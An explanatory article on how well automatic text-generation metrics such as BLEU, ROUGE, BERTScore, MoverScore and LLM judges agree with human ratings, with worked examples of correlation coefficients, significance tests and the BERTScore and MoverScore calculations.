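# How well automatic text-generation metrics agree with human ratings of relevance, fluency and diversity

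## Generated text, references and the kinds of automatic metric

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with software that writes text, such as translations, summaries, image captions, stories and replies in a conversation. Developers need to know whether the output is good and whether a new version is better than the last. They can have people read and rate the output or, more cheaply, use an automatic metric, a program that takes in a text and returns a number. Researchers have long asked how well these numbers agree with human ratings, and the answer depends a good deal on the metric and on which quality of the text is being rated.

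### Why generated text is hard to score

Most writing tasks have many right answers, unlike a sum, which has one that a program can check. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) point out in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that a chatbot can give several sensible replies to the same message. Two people who summarize the same document will also rarely write the same summary.

In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) took three collections in which several people had summarized each document, and scored each person's summary against the others. They used ROUGE-L, a common formula that measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were only 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9, even though people had written all the summaries, which suggests that similarity to a human answer is not the same as quality. In one of the collections, a set of news articles, the best-scoring and worst-scoring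 human summaries of the same article differed by about 35 points on average on ROUGE-1, a related formula.

Human rating avoids this problem, because a reader can recognize a good answer without having seen it before, but it is slow and expensive. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in English–Russian translations, then estimated the time and cost for a batch of 10,000. One pass by one expert would take roughly 3,542 hours and cost about $48,920, or about 21 minutes and five dollars per translation. Detailed error marking by trained linguists is at the expensive end of the range; bilingual annotators without that training would cost about $6,500 for the same batch. Large language models prompted to do the same job cost between $20 and $1,720. Rating even 100 summaries for each system can also take weeks, according to *Evaluating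 Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), and the scores may shift when the annotators change.

Researchers fall back on formulas because even the cheaper sources of human opinion have problems. Reiter (2026) warns in *NLG Evaluation* that crowdworkers may now cheat by passing the rating task to a language model. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoMetrics* that feedback from real users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, is often too scarce in a research project to help much.

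### Candidates, references and shared words

Most of these formulas compare a candidate, the machine-written text under test, with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input and that serves as a model answer. The oldest metrics still in wide use count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two texts share. The sentence "people like foreign cars" contains four 1-grams (the single words), three 2-grams ("people like", "like foreign", "foreign cars"), two 3-grams and one 4-gram. Precision is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the candidate, and recall is that number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the reference.

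BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, builds on precision:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for word pairs, and so on up to runs of four. Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, so repeating a correct word doesn't raise the score. BLEU pools the counts over the whole test set before calculating the precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, which falls below 1 when the candidates are shorter than the references. Without it, a system could get a near-perfect score by producing only the few words most likely to be correct.

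ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is the usual metric for summaries and originally measured recall. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Many researchers now report each as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

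*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses a small example to show how counting shared words can go wrong. For the reference "people like foreign cars", it compares a paraphrase with a candidate that repeats some of the words but means something different.

| What overlap metrics count | "people like visiting places abroad" | "consumers prefer imported cars" |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's single words found in the reference | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
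| Candidate's word pairs found in the reference | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Reference's single words found in the candidate | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Longest shared sequence | 2 words | 1 word |

The sentence about travel scores higher in every row. (Strictly, the four-term BLEU formula above gives both candidates zero, since neither shares a run of three words with the reference. Versions of BLEU for single sentences smooth the counts to avoid this.) METEOR, a later overlap metric that also accepts word stems and listed synonyms, also wrongly ranks the travel sentence higher. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite error too. If a candidate changes "A because B" to "B because A", and A and B are long phrases, nearly all the short n-grams stay the same, so the score hardly changes even though the meaning is reversed.

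References also have a newer problem that better counting can't fix. A reference is only useful as a standard if it is at least as good as the text being tested. Reiter argues that once a system writes better than people do, comparing its output with a human text no longer makes sense. Systems may already have reached that point for short summaries. Casola and colleagues had three graduate students rate summaries of 48 documents without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, summaries from the model Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 for coherence and 4.82 for fluency, against 4.54 and 4.70 for the human ones. The differences are small, but they weigh against treating the human summary as the ideal.

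### From words to vectors

To give "imported" some credit for matching "foreign", a program needs to measure how close two words are in meaning, which it can do with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. In a typical language model, the list is several hundred numbers long. During training, the model predicts missing words in a huge quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

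Early embeddings gave each word a single fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a lender. A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for each occurrence of a word, using the words around it, so the two senses of "bank" get different vectors. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces contextual embeddings, and BERTScore is named after it.

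The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity. One can picture each vector as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity measures how nearly the arrows point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), give 0. Opposite vectors give −1, and vectors in the same direction give 1. Scores computed from contextual embeddings fill only part of that range, so a raw score of 0.85 can look more impressive than it is.

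BERTScore and MoverScore both combine such word-by-word comparisons into a single score for a pair of texts, but they match the words differently.

### Five kinds of metric

The metrics in use fall into five rough kinds:

- Overlap metrics count the n-grams that candidate and reference share. BLEU and ROUGE are the standard ones.
- Embedding-based metrics compare the embeddings of candidate and reference, so a paraphrase can score well without repeating the reference's words. BERTScore and MoverScore belong here.
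- Reference-free metrics need no model answer. GRUEN, for example, scores the quality of the language from the candidate alone, while other metrics check the candidate against the input.
- Trained metrics are models that their developers have fitted to human ratings, with the aim of predicting the score a person would give. BLEURT and COMET are the best known.
- LLM judges are large language models with a prompt that asks them to rate a text or to rank several, usually on stated criteria.

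These kinds overlap because "reference-free" describes a metric's inputs, while "trained" describes how it was made. A trained metric can be reference-free, and so can an LLM judge. In the summarization papers from 2023 and 2024 that Casola and colleagues surveyed, about two thirds of the uses of LLM judges involved no reference.

Diversity metrics fit the scheme badly. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, classify distinct-n and self-BLEU as word-overlap metrics. This matches how they are calculated, since both count n-grams, but neither needs a human-written text. Distinct-n measures repetition within the generated output, and self-BLEU compares one generated text with others.

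### Relevance, language quality and diversity

People who rate generated text use many different names for the qualities they rate. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation details from papers at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They collected 7,418 labels for qualities of text, counting variants in spelling and capitalization as separate labels, and sorted them into 117 categories. Three broad qualities matter most for the metrics described above.

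Relevance has two senses, and researchers do not always say which they mean. It can mean fit to the input, which is whether the reply addresses what the user asked. It can also mean coverage, which is whether the text contains the important content, as judged by the reference. Suppose a user asks what to do in Lisbon and the reference says to ride the number 28 tram. A candidate that recommends the tile museum fits the question perfectly but covers nothing in the reference. Adequacy, the traditional name for a similar quality in translation, has a definition that allows either sense. Celikyilmaz and colleagues quote the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American body that distributes language data, which asks how much of the meaning of the reference translation "or source" the candidate expresses. This ambiguity matters little in translation, because a good reference carries the same meaning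 as the source. In open conversation, a reply can be fully relevant in one sense and not at all in the other, and a metric that compares candidate with reference can only measure coverage.

Language quality is how grammatical, fluent and readable a single text is. A rater can judge it without seeing the input. Most studies collect a fluency rating, which covers grammar, spelling, word choice and style.

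It is less certain that readers can judge language separately from content. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which German speakers rated machine translations on pairs of opposed adjectives. They were told to judge the language and disregard the content as far as possible. The researchers then grouped adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. The largest group explained 53% of the variance and included "precise–vague" and "complete–incomplete", which sound like judgments of content. "Grammatical–ungrammatical" formed its own group, which explained about 10%. The researchers chose the adjectives, so the result partly reflects their choice. Still, it gives reason to doubt that fluency ratings ever measure only fluency.

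Diversity, in this sense, is a property of a set of texts rather than of a single text. A chatbot that answers every question with "That's interesting, tell me more" produces fluent and often relevant replies, but the set has no diversity. Texts can vary in wording (form diversity) or in meaning (content diversity). Celikyilmaz and colleagues list diversity among the qualities that suit human raters poorly. A rater who reads one text at a time cannot notice that the system gave everyone else the same reply. Human ratings of diversity are therefore harder to obtain and to trust, which makes them a weaker standard for judging automatic metrics.

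Yang and colleagues found automatic metrics in about 95% of the 3,334 papers on text generation that they analyzed. In 2025, LLM judges appeared in 46% of papers and human rating in 43%, but researchers have mostly used the newer methods alongside the old formulas. BLEU still appeared in 61.8% of that year's translation papers, down from 88.6% in 2020. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) counted 95 uses of BLEU, 92 of ROUGE, 55 of n-gram diversity measures, 40 of BERTScore and 6 of MoverScore in 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a system.

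Researchers often don't say what quality a metric is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers to see whether the paper named that quality. The annotators agreed only moderately, but both found a stated quality for just 21% of the mentions, and for none of the mentions of BERTScore.

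## What it means for a metric to agree with human ratings

Researchers usually measure how well a metric agrees with human raters using a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that texts with higher ratings also get higher scores from the metric, 0 means that ratings and scores have no consistent relationship, and a negative value means that scores fall as ratings rise. A study that tests a metric this way is called a meta-evaluation. The coefficient depends on both the metric and the study's design, including which texts the researchers chose and whether they compared single texts or whole systems.

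### Three correlation coefficients

Three coefficients are in common use. The invented table below has five texts, each with a human rating and a metric score.

| Text | Human rating (1–5) | Metric score (0–100) | Rank by rating | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation (r) measures how close the points lie to a straight line on a plot of scores against ratings:

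r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a rating, y is a score, x̄ and ȳ are their averages (3 and 40), and Σ means a sum over all the texts. The products on the top line are 40, 30, 0, 0 and 120, which add up to 190. The squared differences on the bottom line add up to 10 for the ratings and 5,000 for the scores. So r = 190/√50,000, or about 0.85.

Spearman's correlation (ρ) is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks. When there are no ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. The two ranks differ only for texts A and B, by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

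Kendall's correlation (τ) is based on whether the metric and the raters put each pair of texts in the same order. Five texts make ten pairs, and the metric orders nine of them the same way as the raters and one (A and B) the opposite way. τ is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs, (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

The same data therefore give 0.85, 0.90 or 0.80 depending on the correlation coefficient, so a Kendall figure from one paper can't be compared with a Pearson figure from another. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) adds that validation studies differ in their tasks, their significance tests and the quality of their human ratings.

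Only Pearson's coefficient depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If text E had scored 50 instead of 100, r would rise to 0.90 while ρ and τ stayed the same. *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) gives a real example from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also runs a competition for metrics. On the 2012 Spanish-to-English data, the metrics AMBER and TerrorCat tied for the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.965, but their Pearson correlations were 0.881 and 0.971. This difference was mainly due to the system that people had rated lowest.

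WMT's organizers switched from Spearman's to Pearson's correlation in 2014 because many translation systems are almost equally good, and a rank-based coefficient penalizes a metric heavily for swapping two of them. For single translations, they used a version of Kendall's coefficient. To avoid a similar problem there, they dropped any pair whose human scores were less than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), because noise in the ratings could explain such a small gap.

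### Single texts and whole systems

A metric's scores can be compared with human ratings text by text (segment level) or after averaging both for each system (system level). Agreement is usually much higher at the system level. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports both comparisons for the English-to-German data from WMT's 2022 competition, in which 14 systems each translated 1,315 inputs. BERTScore's Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.818 over the 14 system averages and 0.263 over single translations.

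A simple model explains why the correlation is higher over systems than over single texts. Suppose that each human rating and each metric score is the sum of the system's general quality and some variation specific to the text, and that the text-level variation in the ratings is unrelated to that in the scores. If general quality has a variance of 1 and the text-level variation has a variance of 9, the correlation over single texts is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Averaging over 100 texts cuts the text-level variance from 9 to 0.09, and the correlation over systems becomes 1/1.09, or about 0.92. Averaging cancels out most of the metric's errors but doesn't make it more accurate on any one text.

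Averaging can't remove an error that recurs in every text. If a metric favors long sentences and one system always writes them, that system keeps its advantage however many texts the researchers add. Agreement with human ratings can then be lower at the system level than at the text level, and a metric that does well at one level may do badly at the other, as GRUEN's results also illustrate.

Segment-level figures also depend on how the texts are grouped. To get the 0.263 above, Gao and colleagues correlated the scores and ratings of the 14 translations of each source sentence, then averaged the correlations. Pooling all 18,410 translations gives 0.270, and treating each system separately gives 0.259, so the grouping makes little difference there. It matters more in the 2023 English-to-Chinese data, where BERTScore's correlation is 0.470 when translations are grouped by source sentence and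 0.287 when they are grouped by system.

A developer choosing which of two systems to release needs good system-level agreement. Someone filtering out bad replies, or picking the best of several candidates for one input, needs segment-level agreement. The best metric for one job may not be the best for the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at the system level, but older reference-based baseline metrics beat them at the segment level.

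Comparing outputs for the same input also makes less sense for some tasks. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) rejects the usual segment-level correlation for story writing because two stories from one prompt need not resemble each other, whereas two translations of a sentence should.

### When there are few systems

A system-level correlation may have only a handful of data points even when it is based on thousands of texts. For example, the BERTScore paper includes the Turkish-to-English test from WMT's 2018 competition, which had five systems. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of their metric on it, including recall, F1 and a version of F1 that gives rare words more weight.

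| Metric | Pearson, 5 real systems | Pearson, 10,000 hybrid systems | Kendall, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.657 | 0.586 | 0.145 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.054 | 0.540 | 0.290 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 0.499 | 0.760 | 0.292 |
| BERTScore, F1 with rare words weighted | 0.826 | 0.453 | 0.296 |

The five data points behind the first column are too few to show that BLEU is better than BERTScore's recall version, even though BLEU's figure there is far higher. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around BLEU's 0.657 runs from about −0.54 to 0.97. In the last column, which rests on about 9,000 sentence pairs, the recall version is well ahead of BLEU.

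For the middle column, Zhang and colleagues tried to get more data points by building hybrid systems. For each sentence in the test, a hybrid takes the translation of one randomly chosen real system. Its human score is the average of the ratings for those translations. With 10,000 hybrids, the recall version rises to 0.540, close to BLEU, and F1 overtakes BLEU, while the weighted version falls from first place to last. Hybrids give a steadier number, but they recombine the output of the same five systems, so they don't show how a metric would score a sixth system.

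A metric can correlate very highly with human scores and still usually fail to identify the best system. Zhang and colleagues also drew 100 hybrids at random, checked whether the one each metric scored highest also had the best human score, and repeated this 100,000 times. For Czech to English, F1 correlated at 0.978 with the human scores of the hybrids but identified the best one only 17.5% of the time. BLEU identified it 13.4% of the time, and a random choice would be right 1% of the time. The test is hard because the hybrids are all mixtures of the same systems, so many of them must be nearly equal in quality.

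One unusual system can also create a correlation by itself. Suppose four systems have human scores of 70, 72, 70 and 72 and metric scores of 30, 30, 32 and 32. The Pearson correlation is 0. Adding a very poor fifth system, with a human score of 50 and a metric score of 10, raises it to 0.99, although the metric scores of the four good systems are still uncorrelated with their human scores. Mathur and colleagues demonstrated this sensitivity on translation data in 2020, and *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces the move away from Pearson's coefficient in later WMT competitions.

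### Noisy ratings and narrow ranges

The human ratings put a ceiling on the correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts, as opposed to inconsistency among the raters. If the raters' errors are random, then

observed correlation = correlation with true quality × √reliability

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect metric would correlate with them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.85 with true quality. Averaging the ratings of two equally reliable raters raises the reliability to 0.67 and the maximum correlation to 0.82, and averaging four raises the maximum to 0.89.

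Noise in the ratings mostly affects segment-level tests, since averaging over many texts removes it along with everything else that varies from text to text. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, name low agreement between annotators as one of three obstacles to testing metrics on single translations. Correcting for this noise assumes that the raters' errors are independent of the metric's. If the raters and the metric share a bias, such as favoring longer answers, that assumption fails and the observed correlation overstates the metric's quality.

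The range of quality in the test matters too. It is easier to rank a set of texts that runs from gibberish to excellent than a set in which everything is good. If r is the correlation in a wide sample and u is the spread (standard deviation) of quality in a narrower sample divided by the spread in the wide one, the correlation in the narrower sample is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes the metric's errors are typically the same size in both samples. If the spread halves, u = 0.5, and a correlation of 0.70 falls to 0.35/√0.6325, or about 0.44. Statisticians call this range restriction.

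Range restriction is a serious problem for fluency now that language models write well. In the study by Casola and colleagues, summaries by Claude 3.5 and by people both scored so close to the top of the fluency scale that the ratings could vary little. A correlation from 2018, when some systems still made frequent grammatical errors, is weak evidence of how well the same metric separates two strong models today.

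### Testing the difference between two metrics

Papers that introduce a metric usually show that it correlates better with human ratings than an older one does, but the difference is often small. The 2020 survey gives the example of two metrics that correlate at 0.70 and 0.72 with the same 500 human judgments. Both correlations are clearly above zero, but that doesn't show whether the second metric is better. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) explains that most statistical software automatically reports whether a correlation differs from zero, but comparing metrics requires a test of the difference between their correlations.

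The standard test for two independent samples is also wrong here, because both metrics have scored the same texts and the researchers have compared both with the same ratings. If the sample happens to contain texts that are easy to judge, both correlations go up together. The Williams test, which dates from 1959, allows for this by including the correlation between the two metrics:

t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) × √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (1 − r₁₂)³ × (r₁₃ + r₂₃)²/4)

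K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2 × r₁₂ × r₁₃ × r₂₃

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the metrics and 3 for the human ratings, so r₁₂ is the correlation between the metrics. The researcher compares t to Student's t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For 500 texts, the result of a one-sided test is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 1.65.

In the survey's example, whether the difference between the two metrics is significant depends on r₁₂, their correlation with each other, because a small difference is easier to detect when the metrics are highly correlated. When r₁₂ is 0.50, t is 0.73 and the difference could easily be chance. At 0.90, t rises to 1.46, which is still below the significance threshold, and at 0.95 it reaches 2.04, which is above it.

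Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in WMT's 2012 competition and found far fewer clear winners than the raw correlations suggested. Only 34% of the metrics significantly outperformed BLEU for a given language pair, and none did so for every pair. TerrorCat had the highest correlation for Spanish to English but was not significantly better than the next four metrics. Five years later, nine metrics shared first place for Chinese to English.

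Graham and Baldwin also warn against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly beat. The test detects differences more easily between similar metrics, so a metric that resembles many of its competitors would significantly beat more of them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth point out in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) that the test assumes normally distributed scores, and they doubt whether it suits comparisons of single summaries.

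### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers have tried several alternatives to a plain correlation, including a regression-based test of 32 metrics. The simplest is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) recommends it as a direct measure of whether a metric identifies the better system. It works best at the system level, because averages over many translations almost never tie. Two single translations often get identical scores, so the researcher must decide how to count ties.

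Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient, but accuracy is easier to interpret. The 14 systems in the 2022 English-to-German data form 91 pairs. Converting the Kendall correlations that Gao and colleagues report gives 69 correctly ordered pairs for BERTScore (76%) and 66 for BLEU (73%). Random guessing would order about half the pairs correctly, so neither result is impressive, and a difference of three pairs is weak grounds for preferring one metric to the other.

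Pairwise accuracy treats narrow and decisive wins alike. Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses p-values to distinguish them. For each pair of systems, the researcher tests whether the first is significantly better than the second, once using the human ratings and once using the metric scores. The pair then contributes 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values. Suppose the human ratings clearly favor the first system (p = 0.02) but the metric scores favor it only weakly (p = 0.40). Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give this pair a score of 1, whereas soft pairwise accuracy would give it 0.62.

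Soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics better. Among the 31 metrics in the same English-to-German data, Gao and colleagues found 31 distinct values of soft pairwise accuracy but only 14 of Kendall's coefficient. WMT made soft pairwise accuracy its official system-level measure in 2024. Gao and colleagues still regard it as a rule of thumb, because it relies on p-values, which depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

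### How much human rating a metric saves

Gao and colleagues proposed a different standard in August 2026. They ask how many human ratings a metric can save when researchers use it alongside people. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, compares two systems that have both answered a large set of inputs. People rate the outputs for a small part of the set, and the metric scores all of them. The estimated difference between the systems is

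D = H + λ(M_unrated − M_rated)

H is the average difference in human ratings. M_unrated and M_rated are the average differences in metric scores on the inputs without and with human ratings, and λ is a weight that the researchers calculate from the data. If the metric scores one system five points too high, that error appears in both M terms and cancels on average.

In experiments on six WMT datasets, combining metric scores with human ratings worked better than using either alone. The contrast was sharpest for GEMBA, an LLM judge for translation. Confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference, when 95% should have. Close to 95% of the combined intervals contained it, and they were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

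For each input, two systems can be compared by the difference in their human ratings and by the difference in their metric scores. When unrated texts greatly outnumber rated ones, the fraction of ratings saved is approximately the square of the correlation between these two differences across inputs. A correlation of 0.4 therefore saves about 16% of the ratings. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, in the last column below, is the average of this fraction over all pairs of systems. MetricX and COMET-20 are trained metrics.

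| Metric (English to German, 2022) | System-level Pearson | Segment-level Pearson | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX, best version | 0.939 | 0.461 | 15.5% |
| COMET-20 | 0.964 | 0.372 | 9.1% |
| BERTScore | 0.818 | 0.263 | 3.3% |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 0.203 | 1.3% |

Despite BERTScore's high system-level correlation of 0.818, a team that planned to rate 1,000 translations could use it to drop only about 33 of them. The reduction varies considerably with the data. BERTScore's was 2.5% for English to Russian in 2022 and 11.3% for English to Chinese in 2023. COMET-20 has a higher system-level correlation than MetricX but gives a smaller reduction, because the reduction depends on agreement over individual inputs. Ranking metrics by this reduction gives results closest to those of a segment-level measure that DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. That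 measure also correlates differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

The ratio has so far been tested only on translation, where it predicted actual savings well in resampling experiments, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across the six datasets. But it does not measure agreement. Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently ranked good texts below bad ones could still score well.

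### Damaged text in place of ratings

Another recent proposal requires no new human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (March 2026), Eigler, Libovický and Hurych had three open language models deliberately damage reference texts. The prompt defined six levels of damage, from 0 (a harmless paraphrase) to 5 (severe invention of false content). A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so the researchers correlated each metric's scores with the damage levels and reversed the sign. They tested 28 versions of seven metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and COMET.

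They then checked whether ranking the metrics using the damaged texts gave the same order as ranking them using human ratings. For answers to questions about Czech and Slovak regional knowledge, the rank correlation between the two orderings reached 0.96. For summarization, the correlation varied widely. It was 0.83 in one set-up using the model Qwen 3 and 0.04 in one using Llama 3.3. For English-to-Czech translation, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.49.

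Eigler and colleagues attribute the weak Czech result to range restriction, meaning that the translation systems are all good, so it is hard to separate the metrics even with human ratings. They expect languages with more varied systems to be easier, but their figures for Icelandic, 0.27 to 0.51, are hardly better. Czech to Ukrainian scored 0.79 to 0.95, partly because the standard ROUGE software discards most Cyrillic letters, which produced some obviously bad metrics that any method would rank last.

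The two orderings can match well even when the correlations differ. On the Czech questions, BLEU with runs of up to four words correlated at 0.34 with human ratings but between −0.30 and 0.03 with the damage levels. The method can therefore help in choosing a metric, but it can't measure how closely that metric follows human opinion. Because the prompts damage meaning, the results also provide little evidence about whether a metric can detect clumsy or ungrammatical writing.

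## How BERTScore and MoverScore compare a text with a reference

BERTScore and MoverScore both appeared in 2019. Both metrics use a language model to give every token in the candidate and the reference a contextual embedding, then measure how close each candidate token is to each reference token. A token is a word or, if the word is outside BERT's vocabulary, a piece of one. The metrics differ mainly in how they combine these comparisons into a single number.

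### BERTScore and the best match

Suppose a reference has three tokens and a candidate has two, with these cosine similarities:

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reference token 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best in column | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

For recall, the program finds the best match for each reference token and averages the results: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.767. For precision, it does the same for each candidate token: (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. F1, which combines the two, is 0.806. For a reference with m tokens r and a candidate with n tokens c, the formulas are:

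R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Recall falls when the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls when it adds something. In the example, reference token 3 has no close counterpart, so recall is lower than precision. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation because it was the most reliable across their tests. If an input has several references, they score the candidate against each one and keep the highest score.

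This is called greedy matching because the program finds each token's best match without regard to the others. Reference tokens 2 and 3 both match candidate token 2, which the method allows. The matching also ignores each token's position in its sentence, so word order can affect the score only through the embeddings.

An optional step gives rare tokens more weight, since a match on "cars" is better evidence of shared content than a match on "the". The weight is the token's inverse document frequency, or idf:

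idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

A token that occurs in every reference gets a weight of zero. Suppose the three reference tokens above occur in a half, a tenth and a hundredth of the references. With natural logarithms, their weights are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and recall becomes

(0.69 × 0.9 + 2.30 × 0.8 + 4.61 × 0.6)/(0.69 + 2.30 + 4.61) = 0.688

The score is 0.767 without the idf weights and drops with them because the rarest token has the weakest match. In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, idf weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't help.

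The last step, also optional, is to rescale the score with a baseline b:

rescaled score = (score − b)/(1 − b)

The baseline b is the average BERTScore of unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for each language and model from a million pairs of random sentences from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. If b is 0.70, an F1 of 0.806 becomes (0.806 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.35. A rescaled score of 0 means the text and reference are as similar as two random sentences are on average, and a negative score means they are less similar than that.

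### MoverScore and the least-cost flow

*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) treats the comparison as a transport problem. Each token in a text has a weight, and the distance between two texts is the least effort needed to move the weight from one text's tokens to the other's. The idea comes from the earth mover's distance, which Kusner and colleagues applied to word embeddings in 2015.

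The embeddings are a little different from BERTScore's. BERT processes a text in a stack of layers, 12 in the standard model, and each layer produces its own vector for every token. BERTScore uses one layer. MoverScore combines the last five with power means:

h(p) = ((z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + z₃ᵖ + z₄ᵖ + z₅ᵖ)/5)^(1/p)

Here z₁ to z₅ are the five layers' values for the same vector entry. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and letting p go to plus or minus infinity gives the maximum or the minimum. For example, the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have an average of 0.3, a maximum of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1. MoverScore computes all three for every entry and joins the three resulting vectors end to end into one that is three times as long as a single layer's vector.

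Each token then gets a weight proportional to its idf, and the weights in each text add up to 1. MoverScore measures how far weight moves between two tokens as the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their vectors. Its released code scales the vectors to length 1, so this distance is √(2 − 2cos). A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.45, and a cosine of 0.4 gives 1.10.

If Cᵢⱼ is the cost between reference token i and candidate token j, and Fᵢⱼ is the weight that flows between them, the program looks for the flow that minimizes

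Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ

subject to three constraints:

- No flow is negative.
- The flows out of each reference token add up to that token's weight.
- The flows into each candidate token add up to that token's weight.

For the toy example, it is simpler to give all tokens in a text equal weight and to use 1 − cosine as the cost. Each reference token then has a weight of 1/3 and each candidate token a weight of 1/2. The cheapest flow is as follows:

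| | To candidate token 1 | To candidate token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From reference token 1 | 1/3, at a cost of 0.1 | 0, at a cost of 0.6 |
| From reference token 2 | 0, at a cost of 0.7 | 1/3, at a cost of 0.2 |
| From reference token 3 | 1/6, at a cost of 0.5 | 1/6, at a cost of 0.4 |

The total is 0.033 + 0.067 + 0.083 + 0.067 = 0.25. Reference token 3 is closer to candidate token 2, but candidate token 2 can take only another 1/6 after receiving the weight of reference token 2, so the rest of reference token 3's weight must go to candidate token 1. With Euclidean distances, the same flow still gives the smallest total, 0.68. Both totals are distances, so lower means a closer match.

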